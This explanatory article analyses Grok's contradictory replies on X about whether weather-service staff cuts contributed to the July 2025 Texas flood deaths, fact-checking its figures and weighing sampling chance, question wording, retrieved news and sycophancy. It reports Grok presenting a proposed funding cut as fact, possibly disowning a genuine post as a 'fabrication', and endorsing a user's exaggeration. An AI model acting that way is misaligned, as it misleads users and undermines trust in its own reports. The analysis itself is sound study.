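# Grok's Conflicting Answers on Weather Service Cuts and the July 2025 Texas Flood Deaths

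## The flood, the staff cuts and what Grok said

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns. On 5 July 2025, the day after flash floods in central Texas, it posted replies blaming some of the deaths on the Trump administration's cuts to the US weather service. Other Grok replies denied the link, stated it less strongly or disowned an earlier post. Some users called the chatbot "woke", while others suspected Musk of making its answers more right-wing. The argument was still under way on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler in a series of posts and, as the news site Musk Watch reported, called itself "MechaHitler".

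The flood began before dawn on 4 July in the Texas Hill Country, where rain runs quickly off thin soil and steep slopes into the rivers. At Hunt, in Kerr County, the Guadalupe River rose about 26 feet in 45 minutes and passed 37 feet, a record, at around 5 a.m. The floods killed at least 136 people, 117 of them in Kerr County. The dead included 25 campers, two counsellors and the director of Camp Mystic, a Christian summer camp for girls near Hunt. Those totals took weeks to settle. On the weekend when Grok posted its replies, the death count was rising by the hour and many of the girls were still missing.

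The National Weather Service (NWS), the agency at the centre of the argument, issues forecasts and flood warnings. It is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), within the Commerce Department. In early 2025 the NWS had about 4,200 staff. By the spring it had lost roughly 600, including about 100 probationary employees and 500 people who took buyouts, according to *Texas floods fact-check* (Sherman, Moore and Jacobson, 2025). The losses came during the cost-cutting drive of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led until late May. Answers from Grok that attributed deaths to the cuts therefore implicated its owner, Musk, as well as the president, and most of the early headlines were about that.

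### How Grok answers on X

Users can tag @grok in a post or in a reply to anyone's post, and Grok answers publicly in the same thread from its own account. On Saturday 5 July the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, shared President Trump's message of condolence. Raw Story's *White House broken-hearted post about Texas victims undercut by Musk chatbot* describes the replies. A user calling himself "Grok's Satirical Handler" asked for a short answer on whether such floods would continue and grow more intense if "the right" went on ignoring climate change. Grok said yes, citing climate models from NOAA and the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science. A second user, Wes Nyle, asked what would follow if all of this were false, and what a fix would cost. Grok did not change its answer and put the cost at roughly $3 trillion to $9 trillion a year.

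The Independent quoted another Grok reply from under the same post, this one to a request for a summary. In it, Grok wrote that models "suggest" ignoring climate change "could intensify such flooding events in Texas". Grok had made the same point slightly more confidently to the Satirical Handler, writing that models "project" more intense flooding. None of these replies concerned the staff cuts, but they show how Grok's answers can vary. Grok writes each reply afresh from the question, the thread, whatever it retrieves online and a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot, usually unseen by the user), and it picks its words partly at random. Two people who ask about the same thing on the same afternoon may well get different text, and sometimes a different verdict.

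### The replies that blamed the cuts

Grok's best-known reply, on Saturday 5 July, began with "Yes". It answered a user who, according to Latin Times' *Grok Says 'Trump's NOAA Cuts' Which Were 'Pushed by Musk's* (2025), demanded a yes or no on whether "two dozen young girls" had died "in part because Trump gutted NOAA and the National Weather Service". *Guess Who Lied About Trump's NWS Budget Cuts*, from the conservative site PJ Media, identifies the user as Claude Taylor, whom it calls a "lefty". Grok wrote that "Trump's 2025 cuts slashed NOAA/NWS funding by ~30% and staff by 17%", and that this had impaired forecasts and led to inadequate alerts for floods that "killed 24 and left ~24 Camp Mystic girls missing, presumed dead". That Grok posted these percentages does not establish that they were right. The question treated the girls as dead, and Grok's "Yes" accepted that before the reply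 corrected it to "missing".

A second reply mentioned Musk: "Trump's NOAA cuts, pushed by Musk's DOGE, slashed funding 30% and staff 17%". *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* has the fullest text of the reply and dates it to the same Saturday. The reply added that forecasts had underestimated the rainfall by half, alerts had come late, and this had contributed to "the floods killing 24, including ~20 Camp Mystic girls". It ended with "Facts over feelings."

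Accounts differ on what prompted that reply. The Daily Beast's *Musk’s AI Robot Blames Trump and Its Own Creator for Texas Flooding* reports that Grok was answering a user who asked who was responsible for the fate of the 27 girls missing from Camp Mystic. The Latin Times places "Facts over feelings" in a different exchange, in which a user paraphrased the "Yes" as "yep, Trump and Elon killed those girls" and Grok replied, "Not my exact words, but close enough." One post could have contained both "close enough" and the sentence about DOGE, with each outlet quoting a different part. Grok could equally have used the same slogan twice.

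The death tolls also differ. The Daily Beast's version gives 27 deaths instead of 24 but is otherwise almost identical. The Latin Times quotes another wording, in which the cuts "were spearheaded by Elon Musk's DOGE". If every outlet copied accurately, Grok wrote at least four posts, though readers tend to remember one or two. That is plausible, since the article that dates the DOGE reply describes "a series of replies" that Saturday.

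Users complained, including the pro-Trump influencer who posts as Catturd, and Grok retorted. The Daily Beast quotes a similar retort without naming the user who prompted it: "Trump's NOAA cuts impaired flood warnings, contributing to deaths", followed by "Facts aren't woke; they're just facts." The last sentence seems to answer someone who had just used the word "woke", and Catturd is an obvious candidate, but the quotation doesn't prove it. PJ Media, relying on a column by Don Surber, also describes Grok as becoming defensive under criticism and doubling down. So Grok responded to at least some of the complaints by restating its original claim more firmly.

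### The replies that did not

Against these stand three replies that pull the other way, each to a different degree.

Grok contradicted its "Yes" most plainly in a "No" reply, which stated that the cuts "did not likely worsen outcomes". In the second case, Grok changed "directly" to "likely" in its account of how the cuts had mattered, which weakened the accusation but did not withdraw it. Neither word shows where the reply falls in the sequence.

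In the third answer, Grok responded to a screenshot by saying, "That screenshot is a fabrication—I never posted it." It then gave what it called the actual facts: NOAA's funding was down by about 30% and its staff by 17%, the floods had killed "43+", and warnings had gone out hours ahead but underestimated the rain. On the link between the cuts and the deaths, it wrote, "No evidence directly ties cuts to deaths yet". Grok had used the same figures for the cuts to support its "Yes", but here it drew a different conclusion from them.

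Besides its replies about the cuts and the climate, Grok rejected a conspiracy theory that a cloud-seeding company had caused the flood. Its 8 July post naming Hitler was a reply to a user who had asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with a post that seemed to celebrate the deaths of campers in the flood, according to Chron's *Musk's chatbot under fire for Hitler praise and Texas flood comments* (2025).

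### Which came first

NBC News reported that Grok posted the "No" earlier on the same day as the "Yes", but Business Insider presented it as a later follow-up.

Most of the popular interpretations depend on the order of Grok's answers. If Business Insider's order is right, Grok blamed the cuts, came under attack, and then reversed itself. The reversal could be explained by pressure from angry users, by new reporting that Grok had retrieved, or by someone at xAI stepping in. If NBC News's order is right, the denial came before both the accusation and the outcry over it, so it can't have been a response to either. In that case Grok told one user "No" and another "Yes" within a day, which differences in the wording of the questions or chance in how Grok picks its words would be enough to explain. Any trend would then be towards blaming Trump, the opposite of what most suspicious users had in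 mind.

NBC News made an explicit claim about timing, whereas a reporter can arrange quotations in a news story for narrative reasons. This is a reason to favor NBC News's account, but not a decisive one. The timing of the "No" also doesn't settle everything, because the "fabrication" reply was itself a softening and there is independent evidence that it came late in the sequence.

The death toll cited in a reply helps date it. Officials had counted 24 dead by the end of Friday 4 July. Raw Story's article on Leavitt's Saturday post gave an estimate of 27, The Independent's article on the same post gave at least 32, and the Daily Beast gave at least 51. The Latin Times reported at least 70 on Sunday. A reply that cites "43+" therefore falls between the reports of 32 and 51, most likely later on Saturday, while one that cites 24 could be from Friday night or early Saturday.

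A death toll in a Grok reply establishes only the earliest time the reply could have been written. Grok could not have retrieved a count before it was published, but it could have retrieved an outdated article. The "Yes" reply may rely on one, since it was posted on Saturday, when the press already had higher figures, but cites Friday's count of 24. The 27 in the Daily Beast's version of the DOGE reply is even weaker evidence of timing, because the user's question also gave 27 as the number of missing girls, and Grok may have taken the figure from there. The phrase "did not likely worsen outcomes" contains no toll, so this method cannot help date the reply that matters most.

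### Reading the time from a post's number

There is a better clock. X gives every post an ID, a long number that appears at the end of the post's web address, and the ID has the time of posting built into it. In binary, the last 22 digits identify the machine that issued the number and a running counter. The digits before them count the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. Dividing the ID by 2^22 and dropping the fraction strips off the machine and the counter. Adding 1288834974657, which is that moment in Unix time (milliseconds since the start of 1970), gives the time of the post:

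time in Unix milliseconds = ⌊ID ÷ 4194304⌋ + 1288834974657

Musk's post announcing that xAI had "improved" Grok is an example. Its ID, given in ForkLog's *Grok, “improved”, grows more politicised and contentious* (2025), is 1941065229926060487. Dividing by 4194304 and dropping the fraction gives 462786014062. Adding the constant gives 1751620988719, which is 09:23:08 UTC on 4 July 2025. ForkLog shows the same date under the post. It was 4:23 a.m. in Texas and the Guadalupe was still rising at Hunt, so every Grok reply about the flood's victims came after the announcement.

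No ID for any of the disputed flood replies has surfaced. ForkLog links to two Grok replies from the same weekend about Jewish executives in Hollywood, which allow a second test. The first reply's ID, 1941719386341114341, gives a time of 04:42 UTC on 6 July, and the second's, 1941722203588108310, gives 04:53. The article that dates the DOGE reply places the Hollywood remarks between Musk's announcement on Friday and xAI's publication of a changed system prompt at 7:01pm Eastern time on Sunday. Both times fall within that period.

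At 04:42 UTC it was 12:42 a.m. on Sunday in New York but 11:42 p.m. on Saturday in Texas. Two reporters can therefore give the same post different dates and both be right, and whether a phrase like "earlier the same day" is accurate depends on the time zone used.

Anyone with a link to one of the missing replies, or a saved copy of its address, can check its date in seconds. A post from 5 July, Eastern time, has an ID whose first seven digits lie between 1941346 and 1941708. IDs increase over time, so comparing the IDs of the "Yes" and "No" replies would show which came later, which is enough to decide between the NBC News and Business Insider accounts. A screenshot can't replace the link because it usually omits the address, and a forger can alter the time shown on it.

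### The gaps in the record

Nobody has established which screenshot Grok disowned. If it showed the "Yes" or the DOGE reply, the denial was false, because several outlets quoted both. If the screenshot was doctored, the denial may have been correct, and Grok would not have contradicted itself on that point, though its statement about the cuts was still more cautious than its earlier ones. The reply does not describe the image, and its reference to "actual facts" would fit either case.

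The other difficulty is that some Grok replies were deleted in those days. Fast Company (2025) noted the removal of one calling the election of more Democrats "detrimental", and Chron reported that xAI took down the post praising Hitler. It is unknown whether any of the flood replies were also deleted or, if so, whether xAI removed them because of their comments about Musk.

The surviving replies are also a poor sample. The Daily Beast and Raw Story plainly enjoyed seeing Musk's own chatbot embarrass him and the White House, and PJ Media wanted an example of a machine repeating Democratic talking points. All three had more reason to quote bold replies than dull ones. Grok may have given dozens of hedged answers about the weather service that weekend without anybody taking a screenshot. The quotations show that Grok gave incompatible answers, but not how often it said "Yes" rather than "No",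 or whether that proportion changed between Saturday morning and Sunday night.

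## Checking Grok's claim about the cuts

Grok's "Yes" rested on four factual claims, about funding, staffing, the rainfall forecast and the timing of the alerts. Grok inferred from these that the cuts had contributed to the deaths. That conclusion could be false even if all four claims were true, because forecasters can miss a storm for reasons unrelated to the cuts.

### The 30% funding cut

In March 2025 Congress gave NOAA $6.1 billion for the fiscal year then under way. For the fiscal year starting on 1 October, the administration asked for $4.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2025). That is a reduction of 26%, though Sherman and colleagues, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, put it at about 28%. Grok most likely rounded this proposed cut up to "~30%"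 and presented it as something that had already happened. Congress had not voted on the proposal by 5 July.

The proposal would have raised the NWS's budget, not cut it. The increase was about 6.7% by Sherman and colleagues' figures, although most of it was a transfer. The administration wanted to abolish NOAA's research office and move some of its programmes to the NWS. It also planned to close the National Severe Storms Laboratory, which had developed important tools for predicting flash floods, so critics had good reason to worry about future forecasts. But the plan could not have affected the forecast for Kerr County in July 2025.

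Congress rejected most of the plan, and the 30% cut never took effect, in 2025 or afterwards. Trump signed the final act on 23 January 2026, according to James's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for CJS* (2026). The act gave NOAA $6.1 billion again and raised the NWS's funding by 8% over its estimated 2025 level, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026) reports. Congress also ordered the NWS to "maintain staffing levels", and the Senate Appropriations Committee listed an extra $10 million for staff at forecast offices.

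NOAA did lose some money in 2025. In January Trump paused spending under two earlier acts that had given the agency extra funds, and in July Congress took back what remained from one of them, the Inflation Reduction Act. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated NOAA's share of the money taken back at $384 million, about 6% of the agency's annual appropriation. The Congressional Research Service could find no full account of which projects lost money.

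### The 17% staff cut

Grok's staffing figure is closer to the truth, perhaps by accident. Tom Fahy, legislative director of the union for NWS employees, said on 7 July that the agency had lost 600 people, or about 17% of its staff. But 600 is 14% of the earlier workforce of about 4,200. Fahy may have divided by the 3,600 people who were left, which gives 17%.

The administration's 2026 proposal contained a different 17% figure, a planned cut in NOAA's total workforce from October 2025. Grok used the number two days before Fahy's statement and paired it with a funding cut from the same proposal. The proposal is therefore the more likely source of both figures, though Fahy could have stated his percentage publicly before then. NOAA as a whole had lost about 11% of its workforce by mid-May, according to a New York Times count that Sherman and colleagues cite. By early July, the White House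 had exempted the NWS from its hiring freeze and allowed it to fill 126 posts.

### The rain

Grok said that forecasters had underestimated the rain by 50%, in the wording that the Latin Times quotes, and this holds up fairly well. At 1:18 p.m. on 3 July the NWS office for Austin and San Antonio, which covers Kerr County, issued a flood watch, meaning that conditions favoured flooding but did not make it certain. The National Weather Service's *Flood Watch* (2025) predicted 1 to 3 inches of rain, with 5 to 7 inches in isolated places. A day earlier the NWS had forecast 4 to 8 inches for the Hill Country, according to the Texas emergency management chief, Nim Kidd, in Michigan Public's *How good was the forecast?*

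About 10 to 15 inches then fell over the upper Guadalupe basin, according to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026). The highest amounts in both forecasts were roughly half that, and the watch predicted only 1 to 3 inches for most places.

None of this shows that staff cuts caused the error. Michael Morgan, an atmospheric scientist who worked on forecasting policy at NOAA under President Biden, told Michigan Public that rainfall prediction was "one of the most vexing problems" in the field and that these forecasts had been "on point". Experts who spoke to Axios for *Trump says NWS staffing levels didn't affect Texas storm preparedness* (2025) partly blamed forecasting models for failing to predict how severe the rain would be.

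The cuts could have harmed the forecast by reducing the number of weather balloons launched to collect data from the upper air. Fortune (2025) reported that staff shortages had led a handful of NWS offices to launch fewer balloons. But a meteorologist cited by the Columbia Journalism Review said that launches from Del Rio, the Texas site that played a crucial role in the flood warnings, "haven't skipped a beat". NOAA's high-resolution storm models were also still in use. According to Scientific American, UCLA climate scientist Daniel Swain credited them with making the flood forecasts possible.

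### The warnings

The fullest record of the warnings is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County*, published on 9 April 2026. Democrats in Congress had asked for the investigation within days of the flood. From July to December 2025, the inspector general's staff visited the Austin/San Antonio office, interviewed officials there and elsewhere in the NWS, and examined alerts, call logs and staffing records. They sought to establish what the NWS had done in Kerr County and did not attempt a comprehensive evaluation.

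The table gives the main alerts from that record, with the state of the river, in Texas time.

| Time | Event | Alert sent to phones? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | Flood watch for eight counties, including Kerr | No |
| 3 July, 7:58 p.m. | Update to the watch, in force until 7 a.m. | No |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | Flash flood warning for central Kerr County, including Hunt | Yes |
| About 3:00 a.m. | River reaches flood stage at Hunt | |
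| 3:19 a.m. | River flood warning for Hunt | No |
| 3:33 a.m. | River flood warning for Kerrville | No |
| 3:35 a.m. | Extension of the flash flood warning | Yes |
| 4:03 a.m. | Flash flood emergency for the Hunt area | Yes |
| 5:10 a.m. | Last reading at Hunt, 37.52 feet | |
| 5:34 a.m. | Flash flood emergency from Hunt through Kerrville to Center Point | Yes |
| About 6:00 a.m. | River reaches flood stage at Kerrville | |

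At Hunt, the 1:14 a.m. warning came 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage, well over the NWS's goal of 65 minutes. Kerrville, about 9.5 miles downstream, got 26 minutes of warning. At 3:33 a.m., almost two and a half hours before the river reached flood stage at Kerrville, forecasters predicted moderate flooding there, but the NWS does not send river flood warnings to phones.

NOAA objected to this comparison. It told the inspector general that its 65-minute goal is an average over all flash flood warnings, and that the office had averaged about 99 minutes across 43 flash floods between 2 and 6 July. The inspector general replied that an average would hide differences between towns. The local figures are the right ones for judging whether alerts were late, because the extra time at Hunt did not help anyone in Kerrville.

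The forecasters also had little information from the ground. The South Fork of the Guadalupe, where Camp Mystic stands, had no river gauges upstream of Hunt. At 3:38 and 3:39 a.m. the forecasters called the county's emergency management coordinator, who did not answer. Three calls to the sheriff's office between 3:40 and 3:43 a.m. cut off immediately. With no witness on the ground, they relied on radar and rain gauges to declare the 4:03 a.m. emergency. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 a.m. but did not reach the coordinator until 6:19 a.m.

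The wording of the phone messages was another weakness. The full text of the 3:35 a.m. alert included the instruction "Move to higher ground now", but the short version on people's phones told them to avoid travel unless they were fleeing a flood-prone area or under an evacuation order. Even the phone message for the 4:03 a.m. emergency did not mention higher ground.

Grok's word "delayed" is therefore wrong for Hunt and Camp Mystic but has some truth for Kerrville. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General documented problems that have explanations other than the cuts: a system that keeps river warnings off phones, a stretch of river without gauges, and county officials who could not be reached.

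### Who was missing, and who was on duty

The Austin/San Antonio office had six vacancies, out of 26 posts according to the union and 27 according to the inspector general. The San Angelo office, which serves other areas that flooded, had four vacancies out of 23 posts. Matt Lanza, a Houston meteorologist, told Sherman and colleagues that these rates were within the normal range.

Three of the six Austin/San Antonio vacancies had nothing to do with DOGE. An electronics technician, a lead meteorologist and a meteorologist had left before January 2025, and nobody had replaced them. In May 2025, three more employees took the administration's incentives to leave. They were the leader of the weather observation programme; the science and operations officer, who checks the accuracy of forecasts and warnings; and the warning coordination meteorologist, who works with local emergency officials before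 and during severe weather.

FactCheck.org's *Staffing Cuts at NWS and the Tragic Flooding in Texas* reported that each office had five meteorologists on duty when the flooding occurred. The inspector general's staffing records show fewer at Austin/San Antonio during the worst hours. On the evening of 3 July, the lead meteorologist extended two colleagues' shifts, one until 11 p.m. and the other until 2 a.m. Only two lead meteorologists worked from 2 a.m. to 7 a.m., and one of them called in more staff at about 6:15 a.m. Both told investigators that two had been enough, even in hindsight. A third person might have started calling the county before 3:38 a.m., but the office normally has two people on a shift. The two forecasters it was short of had left before Trump took office.

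Staff at the office said that the vacancies had not affected their forecasts, their alerts or their support for Kerr County. This is useful evidence, but they were describing their own work to their department's watchdog during a period of job cuts. Three retired NWS meteorologists, who risked less by speaking, gave similar accounts in KUT News' *These meteorologists spent years at the NWS in Texas* (2025). All three thought that the loss of senior staff had hurt the agency, and one of them, Victor Murphy, called the departures a "random brain drain". Their opposition to the cuts gave them a reason to blame the cuts for a bad forecast, but they did not, and all three thought that the Texas offices had performed admirably.

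### The coordinator's empty post

Richard Spinrad, a former head of NOAA, made a better case against the cuts than Grok did. On CNN on 8 July, he said that staffing had been "just fine" for getting forecasts and warnings out, but that the person responsible for checking that local officials had received the warnings was gone. He was convinced that the cuts were "a contributing factor to the inability of the emergency managers to respond".

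The warning coordination meteorologist does much of this work long before a storm. Paul Yura, who held the post at Austin/San Antonio, had spent more than half of a 32-year career in that office. Jeffry Evans, who used to run the Houston office, told KUT News about a call with the city's mayor just before the worst rain of Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The mayor's team doubted it would be so bad, and Evans told them it would be "historic". Before the Texas flood, by contrast, the Austin/San Antonio office sent situation reports to an email list of about 1,970 contacts. Some Kerr County officials had no account on the messaging service the NWS uses to talk to emergency managers. A coordinator who knew them might have noticed that, or phoned someone on the evening of 3 July. Fahy said in Scientific American's *Texas Flood Forecasts Were Accurate but Not Sufficient to Save Lives* (2025) that the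 administration had also cut funding for coordinators to travel to exercises with local officials.

Events in Kerr County that night weaken Spinrad's argument. Forecasters did follow up by phone. According to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees, the county's emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, with nobody covering, and the county judge, its top elected official, was away. State emergency managers had already sent alerts and held planning calls, which county officials "effectively" disregarded. Officials who ignored the state might have ignored Yura too. They might instead have listened to someone they had known for years, but no investigation has tested that.

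Alan Gerard, a former NOAA official, disagreed on 5 July, finding "little evidence that any of the recent cuts to NOAA/NWS negatively impacted services". He stressed that the flood had struck at night, at the start of a holiday weekend, when the riverside camps and resorts were likely to be full. Lanza wrote the same day that there was "absolutely nothing to suggest" that staffing or budgets had played a role, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Both wrote within two days of the flood, before anyone had examined the calls to the county, so their judgements are better supported on the forecasts than on coordination.

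The fact-checkers mostly sided with Gerard and Lanza, although they were testing cruder claims than Grok's:

- Sherman and colleagues rated "Mostly False" a TikTok post alleging that the administration had "defunded" NOAA and the NWS.
- The Dispatch's *Assessing Claims About Cuts to NOAA and NWS* (2025) judged it misleading to say that the administration had left the agencies inadequately prepared.
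- Komar and Dirks, of the news-rating company NewsGuard, called it false to blame staffing cuts for hampering the NWS. They also put the 1:14 a.m. alert about four hours before the river's rapid rise, which does not fit the gauge at Hunt.
- FactCheck.org's *Staffing Cuts at NWS and the Tragic Flooding in Texas* concluded from experts' statements that the cuts did not cause the high death toll, but left open whether vacancies had affected coordination. Of the four verdicts, this one fits the later evidence best.

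Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader who had asked for the inquiry, read the inspector general's findings differently. In Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* (2026), he said they "confirmed what we feared", that "DOGE gutted the National Weather Service", and that lives would be at greater risk until the agency filled the posts. The inspector general had confirmed three departures under the incentives at Austin/San Antonio and one at the river forecast centre that supports it, far fewer than "gutted" suggests. Schumer's warning about future storms had better support. Staff at both offices worried about losing experienced colleagues or contact with local officials, though the NWS had filled the coordinator's post in November 2025.

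### Camp Mystic after 1:14 a.m.

Grok answered "Yes" to a question about the girls at Camp Mystic, where the warning came in time. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees found that campers could have walked to higher ground at any point between the 1:14 a.m. warning and about 3 a.m. The camp's written plan told them to shelter in place. It had no procedure for evacuating each cabin, although state rules required one, and most of the staff had no role in an evacuation. *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report* (Nogueras Ramos, 2026) quotes Michael Massengale, one of the investigators, as saying, "It may as well have been no plan at all."

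Dick Eastland, the camp's co-executive director, was awake and watching the weather. At about 1:45 a.m. he woke his son to help secure boats and equipment, and neither saw any danger to the cabins. Shortly after 3 a.m. Eastland began moving campers by vehicle, a few cabins at a time, without using the public address system. Besides the teenage counsellors, the investigators counted at least 39 adults at the riverside camp who could have helped.

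The committees left legal responsibility to the courts, but their account weakens the link Grok drew between the cuts and the deaths, because an earlier or better-staffed warning would have reached a camp that had no proper plan for acting on it. A more alarming forecast might have made Eastland act sooner, but nothing suggests the missing staff would have produced one.

### How each part of the claim holds up

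| Grok's claim | What was knowable on 5 July 2025 | What is known now |
|---|---|---|
| Funding fell about 30% in 2025 | False. This was a proposal for the following year | False. Congress rejected the proposal |
| Staff fell 17% | Somewhat high for the NWS and wrong for NOAA as a whole | The same. The NWS lost about 14% |
| Forecasts underestimated the rain by half | Plausible from the published forecasts and early rain reports | About right for the worst-hit area |
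| Alerts went out late | Doubtful, since the NWS had published the times of its alerts | Wrong for Hunt, partly right for Kerrville |
| The cuts impaired forecasts and warnings | Unsupported, and two meteorologists had publicly rejected it | Probably false, though much of the evidence is staff testimony |
| The cuts contributed to the deaths | Unproven. The press had reported the key vacancies, so it was a fair question | Unproven. Weaker contact with local officials is the only plausible route |

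Grok's "Yes" can be defended because the user asked only whether the cuts had contributed "in part", and Spinrad thought they had. But Grok blamed impaired forecasts and inadequate alerts, the part of the argument that Spinrad gave up. Its "No" was more accurate about forecasting but too confident about coordination with the county. The more cautious reply in which Grok disowned a screenshot came closest to what anyone could know that weekend, although it also presented the 30% funding cut as fact.

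## Whether wording and pushback explain the different answers

Grok could have given conflicting answers about the weather service without anyone at xAI changing the chatbot. Chance, the wording of a question, the day's news and pressure from users can all change a chatbot's answer. Each would leave a somewhat different pattern in the replies.

### Chance

Grok chooses its words partly at random, so its replies to the same question can differ. This is called sampling variation. The early words matter most because a reply that opens with "Yes" will usually go on to support that answer.

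If a chatbot answers yes to a question 60% of the time, two independent replies will disagree 48% of the time, because yes followed by no and no followed by yes each have a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4). For any share of yes answers p, the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is 50% and falls to 18% when p is 90%.

On X, however, many people ask about the same event and share the answers that surprise them. If each Grok reply had a 95% chance of being "yes", 40 replies would have an 87% chance of including at least one "no" (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Grok could therefore have given both a "Yes" and a "No" on the same Saturday even if it nearly always gave the same answer.

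Grok's replies did vary this much on at least one subject shortly before the flood. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers 312 Grok replies about one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Until X displayed a correction under the video, 31% of the replies wrongly confirmed it. At that rate, two replies picked at random would differ on the point about 43% of the time. The users' questions were similar but not identical, so their wording may explain some of the variation. The same researchers read more than 170 replies about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

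A larger sample gives a much lower figure. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) gathered requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true. Grok gave 23,572 clear verdicts on 19,042 posts, and 233 of those posts received both a "true" and a "false". At most 4,530 posts can have had more than one clear verdict, so at least 5% of the posts that Grok judged repeatedly got contradictory answers. The estimate is rough. An AI model sorted the replies, and its labels differed from human coders' on 3% to 5% of clear verdicts, which could have created many of the 233 conflicts. But the count also leaves out shifts between a clear verdict and a mixed one, such as Grok's change from "Yes" to its later "No evidence directly ties cuts to deaths yet".

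Most posts that people ask about probably have a fairly settled answer, but there was none on whether staff cuts had contributed to deaths the day before. The airport video is therefore the closer parallel. Chance alone could have produced the "Yes" and the "No", in either order.

### The wording of the question

Claude Taylor's question left little room for a careful answer. It opened with "Yes or no?", which ruled out "nobody knows yet". The words "in part" meant that even a small contribution would justify a yes, and "gutted" presupposed that the cuts were severe. PJ Media complained that Taylor had "unfairly prompted" Grok, which was reasonable as far as the wording goes.

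In one case, a more open question drew a reply that was no milder, the one that mentioned DOGE, if The Daily Beast was right about what prompted it. This suggests that the loaded wording may not have produced the accusation. The question as reported asked who was responsible for the missing girls' fate, which assumes that somebody was to blame, but it did not demand a yes or no or mention the weather service.

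Grok may have drawn on context from the thread that the question itself left out. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% of the requests were replies within existing threads. The same neutral question gives Grok different material under an angry post about Trump than under a meteorologist's post.

The question that Grok answered with "No" is not publicly known. Grok's phrase "did not likely worsen outcomes" would fit a question about whether the cuts had made the disaster worse, but that is a guess. Wording is therefore a good explanation for how blunt the "Yes" was, but it is untested as an explanation for why the two answers conflict.

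### The changing news

Grok also draws on posts and articles it finds when it answers, and on 5 July these conflicted. Texas officials were criticising the forecasts, and politicians were blaming the cuts. Matt Lanza's rebuttal, which the Columbia Journalism Review described as widely shared, appeared the same day. PJ Media was hostile to the "Yes" but sensibly pointed out that Grok had to work from partisan posts, months-old warnings that cuts would harm forecasts, and new reports that the NWS had done its job.

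A new source changed Grok's answers about the airport video almost at once. A Community Note, a correction written by X users, was visible by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok went on to cite the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. The note made Grok's answers more consistent, but some later replies still treated the footage as real.

Accurate sources can also lead to a wrong answer. DFRLab found that Grok judged another fake video, of collapsing buildings, to be real based on accurate news reports about strikes on Israel. Those reports did not show that the video was real. Grok made a similar leap in its "Yes" when it inferred a link between the staff losses and the deaths from the fact that both had occurred.

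The idea that Grok's sources changed over time best fits the reply about the "fabrication", which cited a higher death toll than the "Yes" did and credited CNN for the point that warnings had gone out hours ahead. It fits the "No" only if Business Insider was right that the "No" came after the "Yes". NBC News put the "Yes" second, which would mean Grok moved towards blaming the cuts on a day when Lanza and Alan Gerard were publicly rejecting that view. Grok may have retrieved different pages each time, but then changes in the news would not explain why its answers differed.

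Timing also undermines a popular comparison between Grok and ChatGPT. On Wednesday 9 July, ChatGPT answered a yes-or-no question about the floods with "no — that claim doesn't hold up under scrutiny", and cited PolitiFact and the Associated Press. PolitiFact had published its fact-check the day before, so Grok could not have used it on Saturday. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models, tested on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, did better when given selected evidence. The questions also differed. ChatGPT was asked whether staffing cuts "led to" the deaths, a stronger claim than that they had contributed "in part".

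Even without those differences, one disagreement between two chatbots would mean little. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand examined 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. When both rated the same post, one rated it true and the other false 13.6% of the time. In a later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time across 188 posts, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

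### Pressure from users

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to adopt a user's stated view or to back down when challenged. The best example among the flood replies is an exchange, reported by the right-wing news site Breitbart, in which Grok changed "directly" to "likely" after a user objected.

Sycophancy would produce a change in this direction, but the change was small, and Grok might have made it without the objection. Its climate replies had varied about as much, between "project" and "suggest", when no one had objected. The user was also partly right, because nothing on 5 July supported "directly", and a chatbot that honestly reconsidered the evidence would have softened the word too.

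Other replies give mixed evidence. Grok's "close enough", quoted by the Latin Times, looks like sycophancy towards a user who had welcomed and exaggerated the accusation. But Grok resisted pushback when it retorted that facts "aren't woke".

On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). This does not settle whether wording and pushback explain Grok's different answers about the flood, because he was explaining its Hitler posts. The explanation also suited him because it moved part of the blame to users.

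*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured how pushback affects the answers of 11 leading models, none of them Grok, in about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each conversation contained a question, an answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. The researchers also ran a matching control in which they removed only the pushback. Comparing the two separates the effect of pushback from reversals that would have happened anyway.

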